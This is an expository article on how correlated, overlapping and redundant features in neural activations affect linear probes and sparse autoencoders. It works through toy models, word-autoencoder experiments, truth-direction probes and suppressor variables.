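# How correlated and redundant components in neural activations affect probing and decomposition

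## Activations as mixtures of features, and three ways features fail to be independent

A neural network turns each input into a series of vectors, one per layer, and a language model does this for every token (a word or piece of a word). These vectors are called activations. In a large language model, each activation contains thousands of numbers, few of which mean anything on their own. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks represent and compute, therefore treat an activation as a mixture of signals and try to separate them. Two of their main tools are the linear probe, which is trained to detect one concept chosen in advance, and the sparse autoencoder, which learns many candidate signals without labels. Both work best when the signals occur independently, point in well-separated directions and have no duplicates. Signals in trained networks often violate these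 conditions, and each violation distorts the results differently.

### The mixture model

Much of this work rests on one equation:

x = Dc + b + ε

Here x is the activation, a vector of n numbers. A feature is a quantity that the network represents, such as whether a text is in French. The matrix D has one column for each of m features. Each column is a feature direction, the unit vector that the network adds to the activation when the feature is present. The vector c holds the coefficients, which measure how strongly each feature is present, with zero meaning absent. The offset b is the same for every activation, and the noise ε is the remainder. If the French feature has coefficient 2, the question feature has coefficient 1 and all others have 0, then x is twice the French direction plus the question direction, plus the offset and noise.

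*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out the core of this model, without offset or noise, and collects evidence for it. The best-known evidence is arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". Only the step from coefficients to activation is linear in this model; a feature can be a complicated function of the input. The claim that networks work this way is called the linear representation hypothesis, and it has apparent exceptions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes representations of days and months that form a circle in a plane, which a single direction with a single coefficient cannot capture. It adds that correlated one-dimensional features compressed into a narrow layer can also produce a circle, so the interpretation of these circles remains open.

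Many statistical methods start from the covariance of the activations, the table of how each pair of coordinates varies together. Under the mixture model it has a simple form. Subtracting the average activation removes b and leaves D(c − mean of c) plus noise. Multiplying this vector by its own transpose and averaging over the data gives, if the noise is independent of the coefficients,

Cov(x) = D Cov(c) Dᵀ + Cov(ε)

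Cov(c) describes which features occur together, and D describes where they point. The two enter the result only as a product, and a small case without noise shows what this costs. Suppose that an activation has two coordinates, each with variance 1, and that their covariance is 0.6. At least three different arrangements of features produce exactly this table:

- two features with orthogonal directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose coefficients have a correlation of 0.6;
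- two features with uncorrelated coefficients whose directions, about (0.95, 0.32) and (0.32, 0.95), have a cosine similarity of 0.6;
- two features that are both uncorrelated and orthogonal, with directions along the two diagonals and variances of 1.6 and 0.4.

The covariance alone cannot distinguish these arrangements, however much data we collect. Principal component analysis, the most common covariance method, returns the third arrangement regardless of which one is true.

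Covariance alone cannot determine the feature directions, a limit long known in statistics. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* that the covariance of n variables supplies about n²/2 distinct numbers, while a square matrix of directions has n² unknowns. Whitening, which makes all coordinates uncorrelated with variance 1, reduces the problem to finding a rotation (*Independent vector analysis*, 2025). If the coefficients follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, nothing else in the data can determine that rotation. Independent component analysis uses statistics beyond the covariance to find it when the coefficients are non-Gaussian and independent. Features that are absent most of the time are far from Gaussian, so they meet the first condition. But the theorem behind the method also requires independence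 and, in its basic form, allows no more features than coordinates.

### Three kinds of dependence

The first kind, co-firing correlation, is statistical dependence between the coefficients of two features. Suppose a feature for French text has direction (1, 0) and a feature for accented letters has direction (0, 1). Each is present in 10% of passages, and both are present in 8%, compared with 1% if they were independent. The directions are orthogonal, so the French feature contributes only to the first coordinate. Because the features are correlated, a researcher who looked only at the second coordinate could still tell French from other text with 96% accuracy, compared with 90% for always answering "not French".

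Overlap is a geometric property of two features, the cosine similarity between their directions. Suppose a "cat" feature has direction (1, 0), a "happy" feature has direction (0.6, 0.8), and the two occur independently. Projecting the activation onto the cat direction gives the cat coefficient plus 0.6 times the happy coefficient, so every happy text appears to contain some of the cat feature. This leakage is called interference. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), who use the cat and happy pair in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, point out that a different vector can still read the feature exactly. Here, that vector is (1, −0.75), whose dot product is 1 with the cat direction and 0 with the happy direction. They call the vector that the network adds the representation vector and the vector that reads the feature the probe vector. In this example the two are 37 degrees apart,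 even though the probe vector reads the cat feature exactly.

When components are redundant, a researcher can read the same information from any of them. Suppose that two neurons (single coordinates of a layer) both take the value 1 on French text and 0 otherwise. Either neuron alone identifies French perfectly, so deleting one doesn't reduce accuracy if the researcher then reads the other. Any weighted sum of the two works equally well if the weights add up to 1, so the data don't determine how much weight each neuron should get. In the mixture model, the two neurons reflect a single feature whose direction lies along the diagonal between their axes, and the duplication comes from dividing the activation into neurons. The same information can also appear at several layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the layers add their outputs to a running sum called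 the residual stream. Shi and colleagues note that a direction written into this sum remains until a later component cancels it, so probes that succeed at ten different layers may all be detecting the same signal.

The three conditions depend on different things. A new dataset can change the co-firing correlation but not the overlap, which the network's weights determine. Choosing different components can remove a redundancy without changing the network or the data. The conditions are still related, however. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) found that correlations in the training data influence the directions that small networks learn.

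### More features than dimensions

If a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, some of the features must overlap. A space of n dimensions can hold at most n mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of almost orthogonal directions can grow exponentially with n. The overlap between each pair can therefore be small. For a million directions in 4,000 dimensions, the Welch bound requires only that some pair overlap by at least 0.016.

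Elhage and colleagues showed superposition in very small networks. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Sparsity makes this possible because features that are rarely present rarely interfere with each other. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) calculates that when two neighbouring features in the pentagon are both present at strength 1, projecting onto either direction gives 1.31 instead of 1. The remedy from the cat example doesn't work here because no nonzero vector in the plane is orthogonal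 to all four other directions.

Neurons that respond to several unrelated features are not conclusive evidence of superposition. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two features each align with a separate neuron. Rotating the feature directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the directions remain orthogonal and no information is lost. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap of the directions, and require that some decoder (any procedure that computes the coefficients from the activation) recovers the features to a stated accuracy.

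How well features can be recovered depends heavily on the kind of decoder. Another of their examples stores two independent features, each either 0 or 1, in a single number, the first minus the second. A decoder that reads positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second makes a mistake only when both are present, because they cancel to zero. As the features become rarer, the share of variance this decoder explains approaches 100%, while the best linear decoder still explains only 50%. A feature can therefore be present even if a linear probe reads it poorly. More generally, Garg and colleagues proved that if k features can be present at once, a single linear decoder needs a number of dimensions that grows nearly as k² to read all features accurately. Decoders that exploit sparsity need a number roughly proportional to k.

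The example also shows that sparsity alone does not make interference rare, because the argument depends on the features being independent. If each feature is present in 5% of inputs, two independent features occur together in 0.25% of inputs. If the second is instead present in half of the inputs that contain the first, they occur together in 2.5%, and the decoder fails ten times as often.

### How a linear probe and a sparse autoencoder work

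To build a linear probe, a researcher collects inputs labelled for a concept, such as sentences marked true or false, runs them through the network, and records the activation x at a chosen layer and token. The researcher then fits a weight vector w and an offset a so that w·x + a is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent, usually by minimising a classification error such as the logistic loss. Training the probe does not change the network. Finally, the researcher measures the probe's accuracy on examples not used for fitting.

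High accuracy means that a linear function can decode the concept from the activation. Users often also conclude that w is the direction in which the network encodes the concept, or that the network relies on the concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, stresses that probing alone does not show reliance. The conclusion about w fails as soon as features overlap, as the cat example showed, and co-firing correlation can also tilt w.

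A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels on a large collection of activations from one place in the network. Its encoder maps an activation x to z = σ(Ux + e), where U is a learned matrix, e is a learned offset and σ is a function that sets many entries to zero, in the simplest case all the negative ones. Each entry of z is the value of one latent, a unit of the autoencoder. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a sum of learned directions, one for each latent, weighted by the entries of z, plus a constant. The number of latents, called the width, is usually much larger than the number of dimensions of the activation, to make room for features in superposition.

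Training pursues two aims. The first is a small reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second is that few latents are active at a time. The original recipe adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the entries of z:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

where x̂ is the reconstruction and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This has a side effect, since the penalty also rewards smaller values when the set of active latents stays the same, and so biases the estimated strengths downwards. The TopK variant drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the largest entries for each activation. Another variant, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each latent and penalises the number of active latents directly. The average of that number per activation is the L0 of the autoencoder. The same term can describe the average number of true features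 present, and the two need not agree.

Users read each latent as a candidate feature, whose decoder direction estimates a column of D and whose value estimates a coefficient. They typically name the latent after looking at the texts on which it is most active. How well this reading holds depends on assumptions that training does not check. *Llama Scope* (2024), which trained SAEs on the language model Llama-3.1-8B, states the assumptions that representations consist of independent features, that few features are active at once, and that features outnumber dimensions. Levine observes that the classical guarantees for recovering an unknown dictionary of directions require the combinations of active features to be well spread, and that features in networks violate this requirement because they co-occur. The number of latents in an SAE is also not a count of the network's features. According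 to Shi and colleagues, only about 12 million of the 34 million latents in a dictionary for the model Claude 3 Sonnet were ever active. Another team that trained a large collection of latents warned that finding 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

### Three goals

A researcher may want to predict a concept, find the direction that encodes it, or find what the model uses. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale that distinguishes these goals as accessibility, identification and causal deployment, and warn that evidence for one does not settle another.

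A probe used only for prediction can rely on any feature that reliably correlates with its target. For example, a probe that recognises French by its accented letters is useful for sorting a corpus in which French and accented letters occur together. Its accuracy falls on Portuguese, or on French typed without accents, so prediction still depends on the co-firing correlation staying the same.

Finding the direction means recovering a column of D, and the weights of a good predictor are an unreliable guide to it. Neuroscientists had the same problem when decoding brain scans. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) restates the finding that a location can have a large weight without picking up the signal, or pick up the signal without having a large weight. One response is to reverse the model and predict the activation from the concept. *Probing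 artificial neural networks* (2021) recommends using both types of model together, since the reversed model measures how much of the variation in the activations a set of features explains. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) calls the reversed model an encoding probe.

Which features a model uses is a causal question, so answering it requires an intervention. Researchers remove a component (ablation), add a direction (steering) or overwrite part of an activation with its value from another input (activation patching), and then measure how the output changes. Evidence is mixed on whether probes identify the same features as these tests. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews some studies in which probes identified features that the model used and others in which they did not always do so. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) makes a more direct comparison by ranking the same SAE latents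 by how strongly a probe weighted them and by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. The two rankings overlapped only weakly. Ablating latents that ranked high in both flipped the answer substantially more often than ablating the same number that ranked high only by probe weight.

In several chat models, Levine recounts, a single direction predicts whether the model will refuse a request and can also be used to turn refusal on or off. But a component can predict very well and still have little effect on the model's performance. Shi and colleagues describe single neurons that detect French text. Ablating one such neuron raised the prediction loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. One possible reason is that the larger model stores the same information redundantly in other places, but ablating a single neuron cannot show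 whether it does.

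## How networks arrange features that occur together

Training makes the overlap between feature directions, a property of the weights, depend on co-firing correlation, a property of the data. A network learns its feature directions by reducing a loss, and the effect of an overlap on that loss depends on which features are present at the same time. Features that often occur together are therefore arranged differently from independent ones. Whether they are closer together or further apart depends on how many dimensions the network has and on its training task.

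### The first toy models

Elhage and colleagues studied this effect in 2022 with the same kind of small network that had spread independent features evenly into a pentagon, but this time they linked some of the features. In a correlated set, the features were randomly either all present or all absent, although their strengths varied independently. In an anti-correlated set, at most one feature could be present at a time.

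Anti-correlated features tended to take opposite directions. Two features can share one dimension if one is stored as positive values and the other as negative values. This fails only when both are present, so features that never occur together can share the dimension without error.

The arrangement of correlated features depended on how many dimensions the network had. With enough dimensions, the directions within a correlated set were nearly orthogonal, though they overlapped with features from other sets. With fewer, correlated features lay side by side, so that each raised the other's reconstructed value instead of lowering it. With fewer still, the network stored only their sum. For two features with equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, the sum carries 90% of the total variance, so it is the best single quantity to keep. In one experiment with three correlated pairs, rare features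 formed a hexagon with partners next to each other. As the features became more common, partners gradually merged, until the solution matched principal component analysis.

### When interference helps

The features in those experiments came in small separate sets. In real text, thousands of words vary together along comparatively few directions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* examines how these richer correlations affect the learned directions in a network whose true features are known.

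The researchers divided WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, into chunks of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. They kept the 10,000 most frequent words after removing common function words, and recorded for each chunk which of these words appeared in it. This gave 1,621,198 training samples and 180,133 for validation. Each word is one feature, with coefficient 1 if it appears in the chunk and 0 otherwise. An autoencoder compresses the 10,000 coefficients into a much shorter activation and then tries to reconstruct them. It uses the same vectors to write a word into the activation and to read it out again. If dᵢ is the vector for word i, the reconstructed coefficient is

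ĉᵢ = ReLU( ‖dᵢ‖² cᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (dᵢ·dⱼ) cⱼ + bᵢ )

where bᵢ is a learned offset and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Unlike the unit directions of the mixture model, the vectors dᵢ can have any length. The first term is the signal from the word itself. The sum is the interference from all the other words in the chunk.

If features are sparse and independent, the interference is noise. The network then needs ‖dᵢ‖² close to 1 to preserve the signal, and a negative offset to keep small interference from registering as words. Correlated features allow a different solution. Suppose that two words always appear together and the activation has only one dimension. If both vectors equal 1/√2 (about 0.71), each word's own signal contributes 0.5 and interference from its partner contributes the other 0.5, so the reconstruction is perfect.

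The same reasoning extends to many features. Without the ReLU, the best autoencoder projects the coefficients onto their top n principal components, where n is again the number of dimensions. If the covariance of the coefficients has rank n or less, all their variation lies in at most n directions, and the projection loses nothing. The autoencoder then reproduces each coefficient exactly, measured from its average. Since the signal supplies ‖dᵢ‖² cᵢ, the interference must equal the remainder, (1 − ‖dᵢ‖²) cᵢ, which is proportional to the coefficient being reconstructed. The covariance of real text is only approximately low-rank, so some error remains. A ReLU with a negative offset can remove part of that error, which is why the two solutions can operate in the same network.

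Weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of squared weights, favours the solution that uses correlations. Filtering out interference requires a vector of length about 1 for each of the m represented features, so the squared weights add up to about m. The solution that uses correlations is a projection onto n dimensions, and its squared weights add up to exactly n. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the totals would be about 10,000 and 200. These totals are for ideal solutions, and the projection reconstructs the data accurately only to the extent that the covariance is close to low-rank. A tight bottleneck, with n far below m, also favours using correlations because there are too few dimensions to separate the features.

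In a synthetic experiment, the arrangement of correlated features depended on the size of an autoencoder's bottleneck. The researchers generated data with 12 features correlated in a cycle, so that each tended to occur with its neighbours, like months of the year. They kept these correlations the same for every bottleneck size. With fewer than six dimensions, a ReLU autoencoder arranged the features in the same circular structure as a linear one. With six to ten dimensions, it placed features in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to filter out the interference. With twelve, it gave every feature its own orthogonal direction.

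### Clusters and the circle of months

The autoencoders trained on Wikipedia text behaved similarly. With 200 dimensions, the word vectors formed clusters of related words, such as verbs, personal names and sports terms. A cluster of science words contained smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay restored them. They appeared under three different methods of plotting the vectors in two dimensions, so the plotting method is unlikely to have created them.

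In an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions, the learned vectors for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. January appears more often in the text with December and February than with August, and a principal component analysis of the month coefficients also gives a circle. No two of the month vectors were orthogonal, yet a separately trained linear decoder explained 98% of the variance in the coefficients. A linear decoder can thus still recover overlapping features accurately if their correlations stay the same.

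Seasonal words pointed towards the months they occur with. When "December" and "Christmas" are both in a chunk, the interference from "December" raises the reconstructed value of "Christmas". When all twelve months are present, their contributions nearly cancel. On its own, "Christmas" had a reconstructed value of only 0.2 instead of 1. For "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members, reconstruction explained almost none of the variance when the word was isolated, but more than half on real text. In 81% of the validation samples containing "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. When a word occurs in an unusual context, its reconstructed value is too small. The autoencoder's output for such a word measures the surrounding topic as well as the word's presence.

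A word's frequency also affects how the network represents it. In a model with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words to the chosen accuracy, while another 4,073 required a non-linear decoder. The months became nearly orthogonal with fewer dimensions than Roman numerals needed. Even words that the autoencoder reconstructed poorly, with less than 30% of their variance explained, formed meaningful clusters, so a word's position among its neighbours is not evidence that the network stores it accurately.

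Such shapes can also form without co-occurrence. The same researchers trained a network to add integers modulo 113, with each pair appearing only once so that the inputs had no correlations. The integers still formed circles, because the network computed with their sines and cosines. Keeping only the directions for these values left accuracy at 94%, while removing them reduced it to 3%. The researchers therefore recommend checking whether a geometric pattern matches the actual co-occurrence of the features before attributing it to correlation.

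### How strongly correlations determine the geometry

If correlations shape the directions, networks trained from different random starting points should arrive at similar arrangements when the data are strongly correlated. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this with small classifiers. Each input contained evidence for several classes, and the network had to identify the class with the most evidence after compressing the input into fewer dimensions than there were classes. The researchers compared three kinds of training data:

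- uncorrelated, with all inputs drawn independently;
- paired, with each class's evidence appearing together with that of one partner;
- globally correlated, with the classes arranged in a cycle so that neighbours often appeared together.

They trained ten networks on each kind of data and compared all 45 pairs. For each network, they listed the cosine similarity between every two class directions, which gives 15 numbers for six classes. The score for a pair of networks is the Pearson correlation between their lists. Rotating all of a network's directions together does not change its list, so the score measures whether the same classes overlap to the same degree in both networks.

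| Training data | 6 classes in 2 dimensions | 90 classes in 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Paired | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Globally correlated | 0.92 | 0.80 |

The 45 comparisons are not independent because they reuse the same ten networks, but the gap between uncorrelated and globally correlated data is large at every size tested. The same pattern appeared when the researchers made small changes to inputs that caused one network to choose the wrong class, then tried them on another network. The changes also caused the second network to choose the wrong class 5% of the time for uncorrelated data, 33% for paired data and 98% for globally correlated data.

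Correlated features can be orthogonal even when the score is high, as they were in the paired condition. Elhage and colleagues saw the same arrangement in their roomier networks, whereas co-occurring words formed clusters. The task probably explains the difference. A network that has to decide which of two classes has more evidence loses accuracy if it mixes them, and the mixing does most harm when both are usually present. An autoencoder that reconstructs words can use one word as evidence for another. Shi and colleagues likewise conclude that the arrangement depends on the distribution of the features and the training objective, not on correlation alone.

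The relevant correlations can be absent from the labels. Stevinson and colleagues also trained image classifiers on photographs that each had one label, so no two classes could occur together. Different training runs still produced similar geometries, with "cat" closer to "dog" than to less similar classes. The researchers attribute this to some classes being harder for the network to distinguish than others. When they started from a network pretrained on millions of images, which classified the photographs almost perfectly, the classes were about equally spaced and their order varied randomly between runs.

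### Consequences for methods that assume near-orthogonality

Features that occur together can overlap substantially even when most pairs of features in a large layer are almost orthogonal. In the word autoencoders, the large overlaps were concentrated among related words, which are the words that occur together. The average overlap over all pairs can be low despite this, so a low average doesn't establish that every overlap is negligible.

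Correlation also increases the effect of each overlap. Suppose two features have strength 1 when present and an overlap of 0.3. If the second is present in 80% of the activations that contain the first, projecting those activations onto the first direction gives 1.24 on average, compared with 1.015 if the second is independent of the first and present in 5% of activations.

Because the covariance mixes correlation with overlap, positive values of both raise the correlation between a researcher's measurements. Take two features with equal variance, a co-firing correlation of 0.6 and an overlap of 0.3. Reading each by projecting onto its direction gives two measurements with a correlation of 0.86. A researcher who assumed orthogonal directions would attribute all of that correlation to the data. Overlap also matters for dictionary learning, because some guarantees of recovery require every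 overlap to be small. Since features can overlap, similar decoder directions in a sparse autoencoder may reflect the network's real geometry rather than an error.

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why features share dimensions. Features that rarely occur together, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, can reuse the same dimensions to save space, and a decomposition should separate them. Days of the week may share a subspace because the network represents their order, in which case the overlap carries information. In both cases, sparse decompositions return a list of individual directions and don't record which features belong to a common structure.

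Near-orthogonality can still be a good assumption for some co-occurring features. Features within each of Elhage and colleagues' correlated sets were more orthogonal to each other than to the rest, and so were the paired classes. Researchers therefore have to check the assumption for the features they study.

### How far the evidence carries over to language models

Language models show several of the same patterns, including clusters of related features and the circles for months and days. Their training often includes weight decay, and they represent many more concepts than they have dimensions. The vectors of word2vec, an older and widely used word embedding method, also get their geometry from co-occurrence. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* recounts that the method implicitly factorises a table of how often words occur together.

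The closest experimental test in that paper used a two-layer transformer, whose activations contained semantic clusters and an ordered circle of months. But the researchers trained it to list which words had already appeared in the text, which is much closer to the autoencoder's task than to predicting the next word. A language model can benefit from keeping some correlated features apart, for instance when they call for different continuations, and the autoencoder experiments do not include that pressure. Those experiments also require the network to use the same vector to encode and decode each word. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully explain when interference helps and when the network filters it out.

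The small models therefore show how correlations can produce overlapping directions, but not how large the overlaps are in a language model or which features they affect. These are hard to measure because researchers must estimate the directions with sparse autoencoders or probes, and correlations in the data can also distort those estimates.

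## How correlation and overlap tilt a linear probe

Researchers mostly use one of two methods to estimate the direction of a labelled concept. The difference-in-means direction is the average activation with the concept minus the average activation without it. The regression direction is the weight vector of a fitted linear classifier, which also depends on how the activations vary around those averages. Both methods return the true feature direction when features are independent and orthogonal. Correlated firing tilts the difference-in-means direction, while overlap between feature directions tilts the regression direction. A two-feature model shows how large these errors are and when they occur.

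### Two estimators, two features

Suppose that a network represents French text with direction d₁ and accented letters with direction d₂:

x = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + ε

Each coefficient is 1 when its feature is present and 0 otherwise. The noise ε is independent of both features and has variance s² in every direction. A researcher has labels for c₁ only and wants to find d₁.

The average activation of French texts is d₁ plus d₂ times the share of French texts that contain accented letters. The average for other texts is d₂ times their share. Subtracting gives the difference-in-means direction:

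Δ = d₁ + δd₂, where δ = P(c₂ = 1 | c₁ = 1) − P(c₂ = 1 | c₁ = 0)

If accented letters are more common in French, δ is positive and the estimate tilts towards d₂. More data does not remove the tilt, because δ is a property of the texts. The overlap between d₁ and d₂ does not appear in the formula, so if the features are independent, the estimate equals d₁ however much the two directions overlap.

Least-squares regression of the label on the activation gives the weights w = Cov(x)⁻¹ Cov(x, c₁). For a label with two values, Cov(x, c₁) is a multiple of Δ, so w is proportional to Cov(x)⁻¹Δ. Replacing Cov(x) with the covariance within each class, averaged over the two classes, changes the length of w but not its direction. This version is linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for separating two groups. Within a class c₁ is constant, so only accented letters and noise contribute to the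 covariance:

Σ = v d₂d₂ᵀ + s²I

Here v is the variance of c₂ within a class and I is the identity matrix. Up to an overall factor, multiplying by Σ⁻¹ shrinks the part of a vector along d₂ by s²/(v + s²) and leaves the rest unchanged. Applying this to Δ, and writing κ for the overlap d₁·d₂, gives

w ∝ d₁ + [(δs² − vκ) / (v + s²)] d₂

With very little noise, the fraction approaches −κ regardless of the correlation δ, and w approaches d₁ − κd₂. This direction is orthogonal to d₂, so the other feature doesn't affect the probe's output, as in the cat example. Its angle to d₁ is arcsin κ. As the noise increases, the fraction approaches δ and the regression direction approaches the difference-in-means direction, because noise makes the French feature harder to read and accented letters become useful additional evidence.

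### How large the errors are

In the correlated cases below, each feature is present in half the texts, and accented letters appear in 80% of French texts and 20% of others. This gives δ = 0.6 and v = 0.16. In the independent case, δ = 0 and v = 0.25. The table gives the angle between each estimate and d₁, calculated from the formulas above.

| Features | Difference-in-means | Regression, noise variance 0.01 | Regression, noise variance 0.25 |
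|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated, orthogonal | 31° | 2° | 20° |
| Independent, overlap 0.5 | 0° | 29° | 14° |
| Correlated, overlap 0.5 | 22° | 26° | 8° |

For orthogonal features, the difference-in-means direction is d₁ + 0.6d₂, which is 31 degrees from d₁. The regression direction, scaled so that d₁ has coefficient 1, has a d₂ coefficient of about 0.035 (0.6 × 0.01/0.17) when the noise variance is 0.01, and about 0.37 when it is 0.25. For independent features with an overlap of 0.5, the angle between the regression direction and d₁ approaches 30 degrees as the noise vanishes.

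The 8 degrees in the last row come from two errors that partly cancel. Correlation pulls the regression direction towards d₂, and overlap pushes it away. At a noise variance of about 0.13, they would cancel exactly.

A probe's accuracy does not show how close its direction is to the true one. In the first row, with noise variance 0.01, a classifier that uses the difference-in-means direction and a threshold halfway between the class averages is about 99% accurate, although its direction is 31 degrees off. In the second row, the difference-in-means direction is exactly right but misclassifies about 0.3% of texts because accented letters also change the score, while the regression direction is 29 degrees off and makes almost no mistakes. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found the same mismatch in real networks, where concept vectors from accurate probing classifiers often relied heavily on spurious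 correlations.

### The case for mass-mean probes

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) argue for the difference-in-means direction because of the overlap problem. In their example, a model represents truth along one direction and an independently varying feature along another that is not orthogonal to it. Logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction to reduce interference from the other feature, whereas the difference in means recovers the truth direction. They call a probe based on this difference a mass-mean probe.

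Marks and Tegmark also define a covariance-corrected version of the probe, which scores an activation x by ΔᵀΣ⁻¹x. This is linear discriminant analysis, so its weights point in the regression direction. They use it to classify new examples from the same distribution as the training data, and use the uncorrected Δ on other datasets. They treat Δ as the estimated feature direction and Σ⁻¹Δ as the best classifier.

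The corrected version also connects the two-feature formula to logistic regression. Marks and Tegmark prove that, with unlimited data, it gives the same direction as logistic regression if both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance. A logistic probe trained on finite data can differ. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) notes that when there are fewer examples than dimensions and the classes are linearly separable, a logistic probe approaches the widest-margin boundary as its regularization penalty goes to zero. In the two-feature model without noise, that boundary has the same tilt of arcsin κ if all four feature combinations occur.

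Marks and Tegmark tested their estimated truth directions by changing the activations of LLaMA-2 language models. They gave a model two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by an unlabelled statement about the meaning of a Spanish word. Then they added the direction to the activations of false statements or subtracted it from those of true ones. They scored the change in the model's answer so that 0 meant no effect and 1 meant that the model treated false statements like true ones, or true statements like false ones.

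In the 13-billion-parameter model, mass-mean directions trained on statements about cities scored 0.77 for turning false into true and 0.90 for turning true into false. Logistic regression directions scored 0.13 and 0.19, respectively, although the two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. The mass-mean advantage was less consistent in the 70-billion-parameter model, where mass-mean scored 0.58 and 0.89 and logistic regression scored 0.55 and 0.99.

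Part of the gap may come from the size of the intervention. The researchers scaled each direction so that adding it to the average false statement gave the same score on that direction's probe as the average true statement. For a mass-mean probe, the added vector is Δ itself. For a logistic direction at angle θ to Δ, its length is cos θ times that of Δ, or half at 60 degrees. The comparison therefore tests direction and step size together.

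von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, compared probes on a wider range of concepts, including humour, creativity and appropriateness. Logistic regression detected the concepts more accurately than difference-in-means, but the most accurate probes were not always the best for steering the model. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, give a mathematical reason to expect this. A probe vector is a function that takes an activation and returns a number, so adding it to an activation treats it as a different kind of object. Doing so is valid only if distances in the activation space follow ordinary Euclidean geometry. A difference between two average activations does not have this problem, since it is itself a displacement in that space.

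### Where the argument for mass-mean probes stops

The argument for mass-mean probes depends on the other feature being independent of truth. If the two are correlated, the other feature's direction enters the estimate with weight δ, as the accented-letter direction did in the French example.

In Marks and Tegmark's dataset of statements that a city is in a certain country, truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability that the largest LLaMA-2 model gave to the text. In the negated versions, which say that a city is *not* in a country, the correlation was −0.63. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, which would make the statement false. A direction estimated only from the affirmative statements could therefore contain a feature for likely text or for close association between words.

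Training on both kinds of statement should reduce this error. If two datasets are the same size and half the statements in each are true, the δ of the combined data is the average of their separate values, so 0.6 and −0.6 cancel. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the negated statements raised the mass-mean scores from 0.77 and 0.90 to 0.85 and 0.97. But adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements lowered the scores from 0.71 and 0.79 to 0.26 and 0.53, which the researchers found surprising. Opposite datasets help with features whose correlations reverse, and a researcher may not know which features those are.

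A probe's direction can also have a strong effect on the model without being the right one. The researchers trained a mass-mean probe on non-factual text that ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. The probe was generally poor at classifying truth, yet its direction scored 0.70 for turning false statements into true ones in the 13-billion-parameter model. The researchers suggest this may be because truth and text probability had a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish test statements, but they list the result as an open question.

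### Filters, patterns and suppressor variables

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) analyses the same problem in brain recordings. It calls the probe vector a filter and the representation vector an activation pattern, which describes how a signal appears in the data.

In their simplest example, one measurement channel contains the signal plus a disturbance such as a heartbeat, and another contains only the disturbance. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the filter is (1, −1) while the pattern is (1, 0). The filter gives both channels equally large weights, even though one of them contains no signal.

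A linear classifier can even put more weight on an uninformative channel than on an informative one. In another example, the class averages are 1.5 and −1.5 in the first channel and equal in the second, and the noise has variances of 1.02 and 0.15 with a covariance of −0.30. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2). Its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class label, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone and 0.04 for the second.

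Statisticians call the second channel a suppressor variable. It has no statistical relation to the label, but including it improves prediction because it cancels noise in other channels. A confounder, by contrast, is related to the label. Accented letters are a confounder for a French probe if they occur more often in French, and a suppressor if they occur independently of French but their direction overlaps with the French direction. The regression direction can give them a large weight in either case, so the weights alone do not distinguish confounders from suppressors.

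Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the size of this effect. If the noise has standard deviation s₁ in an informative channel and s₂ in a suppressor channel, with correlation c between them, the suppressor's weight is −c s₁/s₂ times that of the informative channel. They also found that two common ways of measuring a feature's importance to a classifier, setting its weight to zero and shuffling its values, give the suppressor non-zero importance whenever the noise is correlated. So if a probe gets worse when an activation component is deleted, that does not show that the component contains the concept.

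### Turning a filter into a pattern

Haufe and colleagues offer a formula for recovering the pattern. For a single filter w, the pattern is

a ∝ Cov(x) w

A filter's pattern is the covariance between each coordinate of the activation and the filter's output. For the weights (1, 2), the pattern is proportional to (1, 0), which correctly shows that only the first channel contains the signal.

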